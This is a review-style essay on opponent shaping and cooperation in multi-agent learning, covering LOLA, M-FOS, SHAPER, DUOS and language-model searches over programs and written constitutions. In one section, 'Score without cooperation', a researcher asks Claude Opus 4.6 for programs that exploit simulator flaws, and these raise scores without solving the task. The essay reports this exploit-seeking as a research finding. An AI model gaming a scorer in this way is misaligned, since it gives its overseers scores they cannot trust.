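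LOLA is limited because it needs to know the co-player's strategy, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates the strategy from observed actions in the Coin Game, where any coin earns its collector 1 point, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. LOLA agents with full access picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. The figure was about 60% for agents that had to estimate the strategy, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour.

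The assumption that the co-player is naive is also false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found an example in a version of Chicken where a crash costs each driver 100 and every other payoff lies between −1 and 1. LOLA agents drove straight to teach their co-players to swerve, which worked against most other learners, but they averaged −85.96 against each other. A rule that reliably finds tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore do very badly in another social dilemma.

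### A whole learning run as one long game

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu and colleagues extended the horizon to an entire learning run with M-FOS. They treat the run as one long game in which each move is a choice of strategy for a whole episode of the prisoner's dilemma. After each episode, the co-player updates its strategy by its own learning rule. M-FOS then observes both players' latest strategies and chooses its next one. Its score is its total reward over 100 episodes. An outer search can train M-FOS by trial and error, without a formula for how the co-player learns.

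Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round and the naive learner averaged −2.14, which is worse than the −2 of permanent mutual defection. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative. It then alternated between defecting and an extortionate strategy, which gives M-FOS most of the gains from cooperation. Lu and colleagues had optimized M-FOS only for its own reward, and exploiting a learner earns more reward than cooperating with it.

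Two M-FOS agents scored −1.01 each, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. Independent training in such games is unstable, so Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents.

The search method could determine whether M-FOS exploited its co-player, even with the same game, co-player and objective. Lu and colleagues used both reinforcement learning and a genetic algorithm, and their main results report the better of the two. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm found a strategy that earned −0.73 while LOLA earned −2.09. Reinforcement learning produced near-perfect cooperation, with M-FOS earning −1.03 and LOLA −1.02.

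In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), Khan, Willi and colleagues simplified M-FOS into a single recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Their method, SHAPER, keeps this memory from one episode to the next, so the network can observe its co-player learning. They trained it with evolution strategies, which test many randomly altered copies of the weights and move towards those that score well.

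One test of SHAPER used a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, where agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. The mix an agent holds determines how likely it is to cooperate when two agents interact. SHAPER scored 22.4 per episode and its naive co-player 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two naive learners. Early in the run, SHAPER picked up most of the coins, especially the defect coins. This left the naive learner with cooperate coins, and it learned that cooperating brought reward. SHAPER was trained for its own reward in both games, but in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma it severely exploited its co-player, scoring −0.1 a round to the co-player's −2.8.

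Khan and colleagues also found that the Coin Game is a weak test of shaping. An agent with no memory scored about as well as SHAPER, because the positions of the agents and coins often show who has just taken whose coin. Trained agents could also collect every coin before a beginner reached one, which kept the beginner from learning anything. A high score in the Coin Game therefore does not necessarily mean an agent has steered its co-player's learning.

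### Cooperation from a mix of partners

If shaping a naive learner leads to exploitation, it isn't obvious why two shapers would cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this cooperation to the partners an agent meets in training. They call an agent learning-aware if it accounts for its co-players' learning, and they developed a method, COALA-PG, to train such agents.

The method corrects how earlier ones assigned credit. A naive learner usually plays a batch of B games in parallel and then makes one update based on all of them. A single action in one game changes that update by only about 1/B, but the updated learner then plays in all B of the following games. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with

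(1/B) × (later rewards in this game and episode + rewards from all B games in later episodes)

and adds up the resulting gradients over the batch. Meulemans and colleagues argue that M-FOS gives too much weight to rewards in the current episode, where defection pays. In their tests with neural-network agents in the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other, while agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected. Lu and colleagues had obtained cooperation in a simpler setting, where M-FOS could use exact average rewards instead of noisy samples.

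The explanation comes from a small repeated prisoner's dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues could analyse exactly. A learning-aware agent that trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even if it began by always defecting. When two such extortioners trained against each other, cooperating was each one's better reply to the other, and both became cooperative. In a mixed population, an agent gains by moving away from constant defection when it plays naive learners, and by moving from extortion to cooperation when it plays other learning-aware agents. In a population of only learning-aware agents, every agent ended up defecting, because none could watch another learn and so none received evidence that reciprocity changes a co-player's behaviour.

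This also explains why LOLA's success depends on a hyperparameter, the number of learning steps it anticipates. After a few steps, the imagined co-player still resembles the real one, which is also trying to shape its partner, but after many steps it resembles a naive learner. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but tried to extort each other when they looked many steps ahead, which left both with low rewards.

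The results were similar in a two-player version of Cleanup. When COALA-PG agents trained only against naive learners, they got those learners to do more of the cleaning. Agents trained in a mixed population shared the cleaning more evenly with each other and used their freezing beam less often.

A simpler mix of partners can be enough to produce cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and no model of how co-players update. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Agents did not know which kind of co-player they faced, and the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

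To do well against random strategies, an agent has to work out during the game which strategy it faces and adjust its behaviour. It therefore learns within each game, even though its network weights don't change until later, and other agents can shape this fast learning. To test this explanation, Weis and colleagues trained an agent only against fixed strategies, froze its weights, and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first. When two such extortioners trained together, they became more cooperative.

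In two further experiments, the agents learned to defect. In one, they trained only against other learning agents and had no reason to learn to adapt within a game. In the other, they received the fixed strategies' probabilities and a label identifying learning agents. The label may have removed the need to infer anything about the co-player, and it let agents defect against learners without hurting their results against fixed strategies. Weis and colleagues tested only the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it is unclear whether random strategies would be the right training partners in a game where cooperation takes many steps.

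### A rule written by hand

Reciprocity can also be written into a rule directly. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, designed an agent that knows only its own rewards but imagines itself in its co-player's position. Let Q(a, b) be the agent's estimated value of playing a when its co-player plays b, and let b̂(a) be the reply it predicts to a. The agent's cooperative strategy is based on

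Q(a, b) + α Q(b̂(a), a)

The second term is what the agent would expect to earn in the co-player's place, and α sets its weight. With the usual single-round payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the co-player always cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates when α exceeds two thirds. If the co-player always defects, cooperating is worth 5α and defecting is worth 1 + α, so an agent with α = 1 would keep cooperating while the co-player took advantage of it.

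Morri and colleagues therefore give the agent a second strategy, which subtracts the imagined reward instead of adding it. The agent switches between the two depending on how cooperative its co-player has been. They report that one such agent can lead standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise defect. The method requires both players to have the same actions and similarly structured payoffs, since otherwise the agent can infer little about its co-player's interests from its own values.

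### How DUOS works

Lee and colleagues use a search to find the rule instead. In M-FOS and SHAPER, the procedure for adapting to a co-player is part of the trained network that chooses the agent's strategy or actions. DUOS uses two separate networks. A small one holds the agent's current strategy, and the other, the meta-network, is the update rule. After the search, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and only the strategy changes during play.

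A match lasts 20 rounds. As in McAvoy and colleagues' model, a strategy is a probability of cooperating in each of five situations, the first round and the four possible outcomes of the previous one. After each match, the meta-network receives the following information about every situation:

- which of the five situations it is
- the share of rounds spent in it
- how often the co-player cooperated there
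- the agent's own probability of cooperating there
- the agent's average reward there

The meta-network also receives the agent's average reward over the match and the agent's payoff table. It never receives the co-player's strategy, parameters, rewards or learning rule. The co-player's behaviour in one match is weak evidence of how it learns, but the meta-network has a recurrent part whose memory lasts from match to match, so it can detect how the co-player responds to changes in the agent's strategy.

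For each situation, the meta-network produces a number between −1 and 1, which it adds to the log-odds of cooperating there. If p is the probability of cooperating, the log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)]. Adding 1 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, and a probability of 0.9 to 0.96. Strategies therefore change gradually, and going from 0.5 to 0.99 takes at least five matches. DUOS then adjusts the weights of the strategy network until its probabilities match the new targets.

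The meta-network makes each calculation twice, once with the names of the two actions swapped, and averages the results. This prevents the search from finding a rule that favours whichever action comes first in the payoff table.

During the search, an agent starts with a random strategy and plays a lifetime of 100 matches, with an update after each. The search maximises

J = E[ Σ wₖ Vₖ ], summed from k = 0 to 100

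where Vₖ is the agent's expected discounted reward per round after k updates. The weights come from averaging four scores, which are the agent's mean reward up to its 10th, 25th, 50th and 100th updates. Early strategies count towards all four scores and late ones only towards the last. As a result, the first 11 strategies carry 44% of the total weight and the last 50 only 12%.

An obvious way to train the meta-network would be to calculate how a small change in its weights affects the whole lifetime. Such gradients can grow uncontrollably, because each update affects the co-player's next update, which affects the agent's next one, and so on. Lee and colleagues instead add random noise to the changes in log-odds and observe what happens. Each starting point gives rise to four lifetimes with different noise. If the rewards after a noisy change exceed the average of the other three lifetimes,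 the search makes that change more likely in similar circumstances. In symbols, the update after match k contributes

(Gₖ − bₖ) ∇ log p(ỹₖ)

Gₖ is the weighted reward from all later strategies, bₖ is the average from the other three lifetimes, and p(ỹₖ) is the probability density of the noisy change ỹₖ. The gradient is taken with respect to the meta-network's weights. This method needs many simulated lifetimes, but it doesn't need a formula for the co-player's learning.

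In the first stage of training, the objective gives 40% of its weight to lifetimes against a copy of DUOS, 40% to lifetimes against naive learners, and 10% each to lifetimes against a co-player that almost always cooperates and one that almost always defects. This mix includes both kinds of partner that Meulemans and colleagues consider necessary, since DUOS is rewarded for shaping naive learners and for cooperating with copies of itself.

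In the second stage, Lee and colleagues freeze DUOS, train a new network, the exploiter, to earn as much as possible against it, and add the exploiter to the pool of co-players. The exploiter has an unfair advantage because it sees DUOS's current strategy before choosing its own. They then resume training DUOS and repeat the cycle six times. In this stage, exploiters account for 30% of the training weight, copies for another 30%, naive learners for 25%, and fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, for 15%.

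### What happens to its co-players

Lee and colleagues tested DUOS over lifetimes of 50 matches against naive learners that learned faster than any in its training. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

To check whether the change in DUOS's strategy mattered, Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS using its final strategy from the start. The naive learner then ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. So the final strategy exploits cooperation that earlier strategies created, much as M-FOS does. This doesn't show that a strategy must change to teach cooperation, since a fixed one such as tit-for-tat might also teach it. But always playing tit-for-tat could not have earned as much as DUOS did.

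The rewards, averaged per round over the whole lifetime, show who benefited from this cooperation. In this game, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each 1.

| Co-player in the prisoner's dilemma | DUOS's reward | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| Copy of DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| LOLA, estimating its co-player's strategy | 2.58 | 2.76 |
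| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |

DUOS led the naive learner to cooperate, but the learner earned less than it would have from permanent mutual defection. With LOLA, DUOS came fairly close to mutual cooperation. With SHAPER and M-FOS, each player earned well under 3. A search based on total reward would count the pairing with the naive learner as a partial success, because its total of 4.86 is well above the 2 that two defectors earn together, even though DUOS received most of it.

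DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma, although it earned less than its co-player in six of eight pairings. Its advantage came partly from its pairing with the naive learner, where it earned more than any other entrant did. Without that pairing, its average falls from 2.18 to 1.93, still slightly above the 1.83 for LOLA, the runner-up in the full tournament.

Lee and colleagues also ran tournaments in Matching Pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

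| Game | DUOS's training game | DUOS's rank | DUOS's score | Best rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Same | 1st of 9 | 2.18 | 1.96 |
| Matching Pennies | Same | 2nd of 7 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | 3rd of 7 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Stag Hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | 5th of 7 | 3.42 | 3.67 |
| Coin Game | Same | 3rd of 5 | 0.048 | 0.334 |

With each game's scores rescaled to run from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best, DUOS averaged 0.815 over the five games. SHAPER came second with 0.713, followed by M-FOS with 0.614 and the naive learner with 0.391. Only these four entered every game.

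The overall ranking is better evidence of average performance in this group than of cooperation. The M-FOS and SHAPER entrants had trained only against naive learners, while DUOS had also trained against copies of itself, fixed strategies and exploiters, so its success may be due as much to its training partners as to its form. Lee and colleagues also flag SHAPER's entry in the prisoner's dilemma because their version fell slightly short in a reproduction test. They excluded two other shaping methods whose published results they could not reproduce. However, DUOS had less information than several rivals. For example, M-FOS and the naive learner could see their co-players' strategies in the games with payoff tables.

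The exploiters in the second stage helped mostly in Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Lee and colleagues measured exploitability as how much more a newly trained exploiter earned against a rule than a reference strategy would have. In Matching Pennies, DUOS's exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144, and DUOS beat all six of its rivals, up from three. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, which could be due to chance, and the tournament score barely changed.

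### Cooperation between copies

When DUOS played the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, both players cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the lifetime and in 99.8% by the end. Rules from separate training runs cooperated with each other in much the same way, so the cooperation does not depend on the two rules being identical.

However, this cooperation is partly built into the objective. In self-play, the search credits both copies with the mean of their two rewards. If one copy exploits the other and earns 5 while the other earns 0, each is credited with 2.5, which is less than the 3 each would get from mutual cooperation. In a search on self-play alone, the two players would therefore have the same interests.

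Lee and colleagues reasonably defend this scoring for a version trained only in self-play. Both copies use the same rule and the game is symmetric, so each copy's expected reward equals the expected mean of the two. The mean therefore gives an unbiased estimate of how a change to the shared rule would affect one copy's own expected reward. On this view, the scoring adds no concern for others. The players have a common interest because the rule changes for both at once, just as members of a group did when Wang and colleagues gave them all the same evolved reward module.

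But a rival designer who alone switched to a more exploitative rule would keep the full gain, and self-play never tests this. The exploiters partly test it, because they train only for their own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the low exploitability of DUOS after training suggests that such rivals would not gain much more against it than against tit-for-tat. This is better evidence of robustness than the cooperation between copies, although its strength depends on how good the exploiters are.

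M-FOS started two separately initialised agents against naive learners before training them in self-play, where each maximised its own reward. Lee and colleagues reproduced this procedure and found nearly full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from the first match. Shapers can therefore cooperate without shared credit. But M-FOS could see both players' strategies and set its own directly, while DUOS had to begin each lifetime with a random strategy and learn from the matches.

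### Transfer and the limits of the learned rule

The Chicken and Stag Hunt tournaments tested zero-shot transfer by using the rule learned in the prisoner's dilemma without retuning it. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained separate rules in each of the two games and entered those instead. These results come from tournaments without SHAPER.

| | Chicken: transferred rule | Chicken: rule trained there | Stag Hunt: transferred rule | Stag Hunt: rule trained there |
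|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament score | 1.810 | 2.105 | 3.415 | 3.667 |
| Rank among six | 1st | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |
| Reward against a copy | 2.920 | 2.903 | 3.803 | 3.905 |
| Exploitability | 0.020 | 0.885 | 0.035 | 0.022 |

In Stag Hunt, transfer lowered the rule's score by 0.25 points and its ranking by two places. The transferred rule still coordinated well with copies of itself, but it earned more than each of its rivals only because it sometimes gave up the higher reward of hunting together.

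The results in Chicken are harder to judge. The rule trained on Chicken scored higher than the transferred rule but ranked lower and was far more exploitable. It learned to swerve when a co-player kept driving straight, so against M-FOS it earned 0.98 and M-FOS earned about 3.87. The transferred rule did not give way and usually crashed, so it earned 0.11 and M-FOS earned 0.30. Swerving is the better reply to a co-player that won't change, but it rewards designers for building agents that never give way. A search that scored only tournament reward would select the trained rule, and one that also penalised exploitability might select the transferred one.

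Both results are encouraging for a rule trained on only one game, but they don't show that DUOS learned how to respond to different payoffs. The meta-network receives the agent's payoff table, but each rule was trained on a single game, so this input never varied except in the version with swapped action names. Training therefore provided no information about how a higher temptation payoff or a worse crash should change the agent's updates. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation also gives the highest total reward, so reciprocity learned in the prisoner's dilemma may be enough to do well with a copy.

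The Coin Game has too many situations for the rule to specify a separate change in each one, so Lee and colleagues designed a more restricted rule for this game instead. It divides play into nine scenarios according to which coins the two players last picked up. In each scenario, the rule multiplies an ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between −1 and 1. A policy-gradient step makes actions more likely if they led to higher rewards than expected. A multiplier of 1 leaves the step unchanged, 0 cancels it, and −1 reverses it.

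After training, all nine multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00, so the learned rule was practically identical to the ordinary policy gradient and did no recognisable shaping. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because the rule's form only lets it rescale or reverse a standard step.

Another of their experiments suggests that the training partners also mattered. When they trained the same form of rule only in self-play, its copies earned an average of 0.075 per step over a lifetime, about as much as M-FOS agents trained for self-play. Copies of the tournament version earned only 0.014. So a rule of this restricted form can do better with copies of itself than the ordinary policy gradient does, even if no such rule can shape unfamiliar learners.

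Lee and colleagues list as a limitation that they had to train a separate rule for each game. They suggest training one rule on several games, because more varied training environments improved the rules discovered for single agents. They also propose trying other forms of rule in larger social dilemmas such as Cleanup and Harvest.

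## What do language models find when they search over programs, prompts and rules?

It is hard to tell from DUOS's weights how it responds to a defection. Language models can search over candidates that people can read, such as programs, sets of instructions or lists of rules in English. Most evolutionary searches make small random changes to a candidate, but a language model can introduce a whole division of labour in one rewrite. It is given the candidate and its scores, and it rewrites the candidate using what it learned in training about games, programming and human institutions.

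Readable candidates also make overfitting easier to spot, because a reader can sometimes see which parts suit only the game used in the search.

### Writing, scoring and rewriting a program

Gallego (2026), in *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used language models to write programs for Gathering and Cleanup. Each program is a Python function that receives the complete state of the game and an agent's number, and returns that agent's next action. All ten agents run the same program, but it can give them different jobs because it knows their numbers. The search, which Gallego published in March 2026, works as follows:

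1. The model reads a description of the game and writes a first program.
2. Automatic checks look for forbidden operations, and a 50-step trial looks for errors. If a program fails, the model sees the error message and tries again.
3. Ten copies of the program play 1,000-step episodes with five random seeds.
4. The model reads its program and the results, and writes an improved version.

The model revises its program three times. Its weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from the code and results that it reads.

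In Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6's first programs lost the group an average of 1.01 points per time step, while its revised programs earned more than 1 point. Agents trained by Q-learning for 1,000 episodes still lost 0.16. The comparison with Q-learning gives the language models an advantage, because the Q-learners had access to only eight hand-picked features of the game, while the programs could use the whole map and call ready-made route-finding functions.

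Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the model saw only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also saw four social measures with short definitions:

- efficiency, the group's total reward per time step
- equality, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and can be negative when rewards are very unequal
- sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their rewards
- peace, the average number of agents that no rival has knocked out of play

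In both cases, the instructions were to produce a program that maximises reward per agent. The table gives the average efficiency over three runs, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Game and model | Average reward only | With social measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) |
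| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) |

The extra feedback raised average efficiency by 54% and 20% in Cleanup and made almost no difference in Gathering. The Cleanup result is suggestive at best, because there were only three runs per cell and the ranges were wide and overlapping.

The efficiency figure itself can't have helped. With ten agents and 1,000 steps, it always equals the average reward divided by 100, so it gave the model no new information. The other measures could help because different mistakes can produce the same average reward. If too few agents clean, the apples stop growing and agents earn most of their rewards early. If too many clean, apples keep growing but few agents are free to pick them. Sustainability can distinguish these two cases.

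The programs fit this explanation. When the feedback was the average reward alone, one program let only four of the ten agents clean, each at its own fixed level of pollution. When the feedback also included the social measures, a program adjusted the number of cleaners to the pollution, up to seven, and moved them to where one shot would remove the most waste. In Gathering, the fuller feedback led to a program that assigned each apple to the nearest agent and never attacked. A program written without the fuller feedback also divided the map, but it used moves for fighting.

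### Score without cooperation

A search over programs can also find ones that cheat. Gallego asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, for programs that would raise their score by exploiting flaws in the simulator. It wrote five, and all passed the automatic checks. In Cleanup, an agent that ran one of these programs among nine simple apple collectors raised its reward from 17 to as much as 1,000.

Some of the programs also raised the whole group's scores. One reached an efficiency of 5.99, higher than any ordinary program in either game, without solving the problem of who should clean. A search that ranked programs only by welfare would have placed it above every ordinary program. But Gallego had told the model to look for flaws, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary search would find them.

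### A coding agent redesigns the search

Someone still has to choose the instructions, the feedback and the number of revisions. In the two-level search of May 2026, Gallego gave these choices to a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands. The coding agent was Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 again wrote the programs that played the games. The coding agent could change four things:

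- the instructions for the program-writing model
- the feedback which that model receives after each test
- the helper functions that programs can call, such as one that measures pollution
- settings such as the number of revisions, the number of seeds and the amount of reasoning allowed

It could read the simulator's code but not edit the simulator, the scoring or the automatic checks. In each round, it looked at the best version so far and the history of edits, proposed a change, and reran the program-writing loop. It kept the change if the score rose by any amount and otherwise undid it.

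Eight of the 12 runs used Cleanup, with two runs for each combination of program-writing model and target. The other four used Gathering, with total reward as the target. In 100 rounds, the coding agent kept 47 changes and discarded 46. The remaining seven rounds tested an unedited version.

Gallego compared the results with the hand-designed loop and with GEPA, an existing method that improves only the instructions. GEPA used a similar number of tests. The table shows averages for Cleanup.

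| Program-writing model | Target and measure | Hand-designed loop | GEPA | Two-level search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Efficiency | 1.93 | 1.34 | 3.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Efficiency | 0.86 | 1.04 | 3.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent's reward | −159 | 143 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent's reward | −151 | −147 | 179 |

In a four-agent version of Gathering, average efficiency rose from 2.04 to 2.49 with Gemini and from 0.03 to 2.52 with Sonnet. When the search targeted total reward, it nearly eliminated the difference between the two models in both games.

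Many of the useful edits prevented the program-writing model from spoiling its own work. At least 11 of the discarded changes failed because the model revised a working program too many times, and eight failed because the instructions were too detailed. In one run, the coding agent added a warning, shown once efficiency reached 2.5, to leave the program almost unchanged. In another, it found that Sonnet wrote runaway code when allowed to reason at length, so it lowered the limit on reasoning.

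### How large was the improvement?

The gain with Gemini may be smaller than it appears in the table. In the March study, Gallego used the same hand-designed feedback in ten-agent Cleanup and found an average efficiency of 2.75, compared with 1.93 in May. The rise to 3.20 is 16% when measured from 2.75, instead of 66% when measured from 1.93. One of the March runs reached 3.49, more than any Gemini run in the two-level search.

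The two-level search also had more chances to succeed. For the two Gemini runs that aimed at total reward, the reported result is the best of 11 and 18 versions, respectively. Picking the best of many attempts creates the upward bias described earlier and also makes separate runs look more consistent, even if no edit helps. A fairer comparison would run the hand-designed loop equally often and keep its best program.

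Luck can't explain all of the improvement, because the average program also improved, reaching an efficiency between 2.5 and 3.0 in Cleanup. The gain with Sonnet is also too large to dismiss, since no run with the hand-designed feedback exceeded 1.73 in either study.

The exact final scores are still biased upwards, because the supposedly held-out seeds were also used to choose which edits to keep. The scores were also noisy. Identical settings gave the worst-off agent 295 on one set of seeds and 100 on another, so the coding agent increased the number of seeds from 5 to 8 and then 12. Using more seeds reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

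Results also depend on chance because the program-writing model may write a different program each time it receives the same instructions. Testing one saved program on new seeds would not be enough to measure how good the redesigned loop is. An unbiased test would freeze the loop, have it write several new programs, and score them on new seeds.

Gallego inspected the final versions and also found no settings chosen for particular seeds. This makes overfitting to seeds, the crudest kind, less likely, but doesn't rule out overfitting to the game. For example, the warning at an efficiency of 2.5 doesn't depend on any seed, but 2.5 is a high score only in this version of Cleanup.

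### Why some runs shared the cleaning

The clearest result is that the coding agent wrote an explicit fairness mechanism into the instructions in all four Cleanup runs that aimed to help the worst-off agent, and in none of the four that aimed at total reward. If the target made no difference, the chance that the four runs with such a mechanism would be exactly the four that aimed to help the worst-off agent would be 1 in 70.

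Three of the four mechanisms were duty rotas. In the best Gemini program, an agent's role depends on

(agent number + number of completed 50-step shifts) mod 10

Agents whose result is 1, 4 or 8 clean, and the rest pick apples. Three agents therefore clean in each shift, and over 1,000 steps every agent cleans for 300. One of the two Sonnet runs found a different solution, in which all agents clean when pollution passes 22% and go back to picking apples when it falls below 8%. The worst-off agent under this solution earned 200, slightly more than under Sonnet's rota.

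The best program for total reward also matched the number of cleaners to the pollution, but it always chose the lowest-numbered agents to clean. Two agents cleaned even when the river was almost clear. The group earned 3.25 per step, while the worst-off agent finished at −182.

The coding agent's own instructions were the same for both targets, apart from the name of the measure. They suggested assigning roles but did not mention rotas or connect any strategy with fairness. The agent evidently worked out from the target and the scores that permanent cleaners were a problem. The program-writing model had less to discover, because the coding agent gave it the formula for the rota almost word for word.

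Shared cleaning is also an unsurprising result of searching for a high reward for the worst-off agent. Each cleaning shot loses the agent a point, so an agent that cleans all the time must finish below zero. Any program that scores well on this target has to spread these losses across agents somehow. The solution is sensible but probably not new, since language models' training data will have included many duty rotas. All 12 runs also used the same coding agent, so another model might have chosen differently.

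In Gathering, no separate fairness target was needed. No agent there has to do work that earns it no reward, and programs optimized only for total reward divided the apples by territory and reached equality above 0.94.

Oddly, a search with a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, reached a higher efficiency in Cleanup when it aimed at the worst-off agent's reward (1.71) than when it aimed at total reward (0.87). Gallego suggests that the fairness target pushed the search towards an organised rota, which helped a model that was poor at planning the work by itself. Each figure comes from a single run, but the result suggests that the best target for a search may not always be the quantity its designer cares about.

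### A schedule for ten agents

One program runs all ten agents, so, as Gallego cautions, a schedule can work well even if self-interested agents would not keep to it. They probably would not keep to the Gemini program's schedule, which assigns duties using only the clock and the agents' numbers. If one agent stopped cleaning and picked apples instead, the other nine would carry on as before. That agent would no longer give up anything to clean, but would bear only part of the resulting loss of apples. The others could not punish it, because the instructions ruled out the penalty beam. In terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents are unconditional cooperators, and their nearly equal rewards don't make the arrangement more stable.

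The rotas also depend on features of these gridworlds. Each agent has its own number, reads the same clock and sees the whole map. Gemini's program has a special case for exactly ten agents, with the three cleaning roles spaced out along the river. Sonnet's rota keeps its apple pickers in each of five zones for 200 steps, so every agent visits every zone once in a 1,000-step episode. Taking turns could work in many other settings, but another game would need different numbers and perhaps another way to agree on whose turn it is.

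### Evolving a written constitution

Rules written in English may seem less tied to one game than a program does. Kumar, Saito and colleagues evolved such rules for groups of language-model agents in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (February 2026). Each constitution is a list of rules in order of priority, which every agent receives in its instructions. The agents choose their own actions, so a constitution can influence them but doesn't control them as a program would.

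Six agents live on a six-by-six grid for 40 turns. Three of them need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. An agent sees only the squares next to it and takes one action per turn. It can move, gather, deposit, send a message, give resources away, steal or attack. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two agents survive.

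Kumar and colleagues scored each society by

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

Here P is the average completion of the two projects, V is the share of agents that survive, and C measures attacks and thefts on a scale from 0 to 1. Since V can't exceed one third, the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search started from an adversarial constitution that told agents to sabotage their rivals, hoard resources and put themselves first. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B read a constitution with its scores and proposed a better one. The search kept three separate populations of ten constitutions and copied the best fifth of each to a neighbouring population every five rounds. It tested each candidate in two simulations, where GPT-OSS-120B also played the agents.

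The main comparison used ten simulations per constitution. "Social actions" are messages and gifts.

| Constitution | Score | Project completion | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0 | 26% | 10.2% |
| "Be helpful, be harmless, be honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules, in this order:

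1. If you are carrying something your team needs, deposit it immediately.
2. Keep your deposits above those of your lowest teammate.
3. If you have nothing to deposit and are standing on a needed resource, gather it.
4. Move towards whatever your team is shortest of.
5. Give surplus resources to nearby teammates.
6. Announce a location only if it holds at least two needed resources.
7. Don't attack or steal unless someone attacks you in the same turn.

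Removing the aggression raised the score to 0.104 in the first round of the search, choosing targets by what the team lacked raised it to 0.517 by round 18, and the deposit rule raised it to 0.577 in round 23. Agents told to be helpful and honest often announced that they had found wood when they could have deposited it. Kumar and colleagues conclude that precise rules make agents predictable enough to coordinate without talking.

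That conclusion depends on the game. In this one, a message uses up the agent's whole turn, and agents can already see their team's progress, so there is little reason to talk. If agents could send messages without losing a turn, or if they had to agree on a plan, a rule against most messages might do harm.

The winning rules are also weak evidence about cooperation. Depositing helps the group finish its projects, but it also protects the agent from elimination, so following the most important rule requires no sacrifice. Group and individual interests conflict mainly over sabotage, because an agent can survive by holding back a rival. The evolved rules allow sabotage only in response to an attack, and no agent attacked in these simulations, so the exception had no effect. Unlike a search that evolves constitutions against each other, this one gave every agent the same constitution, so it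 never tested how the rules would fare against a group that kept the adversarial ones. The second rule also can't succeed for everyone, because some member of each team must have the fewest deposits.

The comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 is less fair than it looks. Kumar and colleagues say that the model knew the objective, but the prompt they reproduce explains the game without giving the formula for S, and even states that there is no explicit winner. The evolutionary search, by contrast, received the score, project completion and conflict rate for its candidates. The result therefore leaves open whether a language model could write equally good rules if it knew the objective.

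A more basic problem is that the reported productivity, 91%, is higher than the stated rules allow. With one elimination every ten turns, the agents have 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns between them. The rules let an agent gather one unit per turn, and the two projects need 300 units. Even if every agent gathered on every turn and deposits took no time, the group could collect only 60% of what it needed. Either the simulator or the productivity measure must differ from its description.

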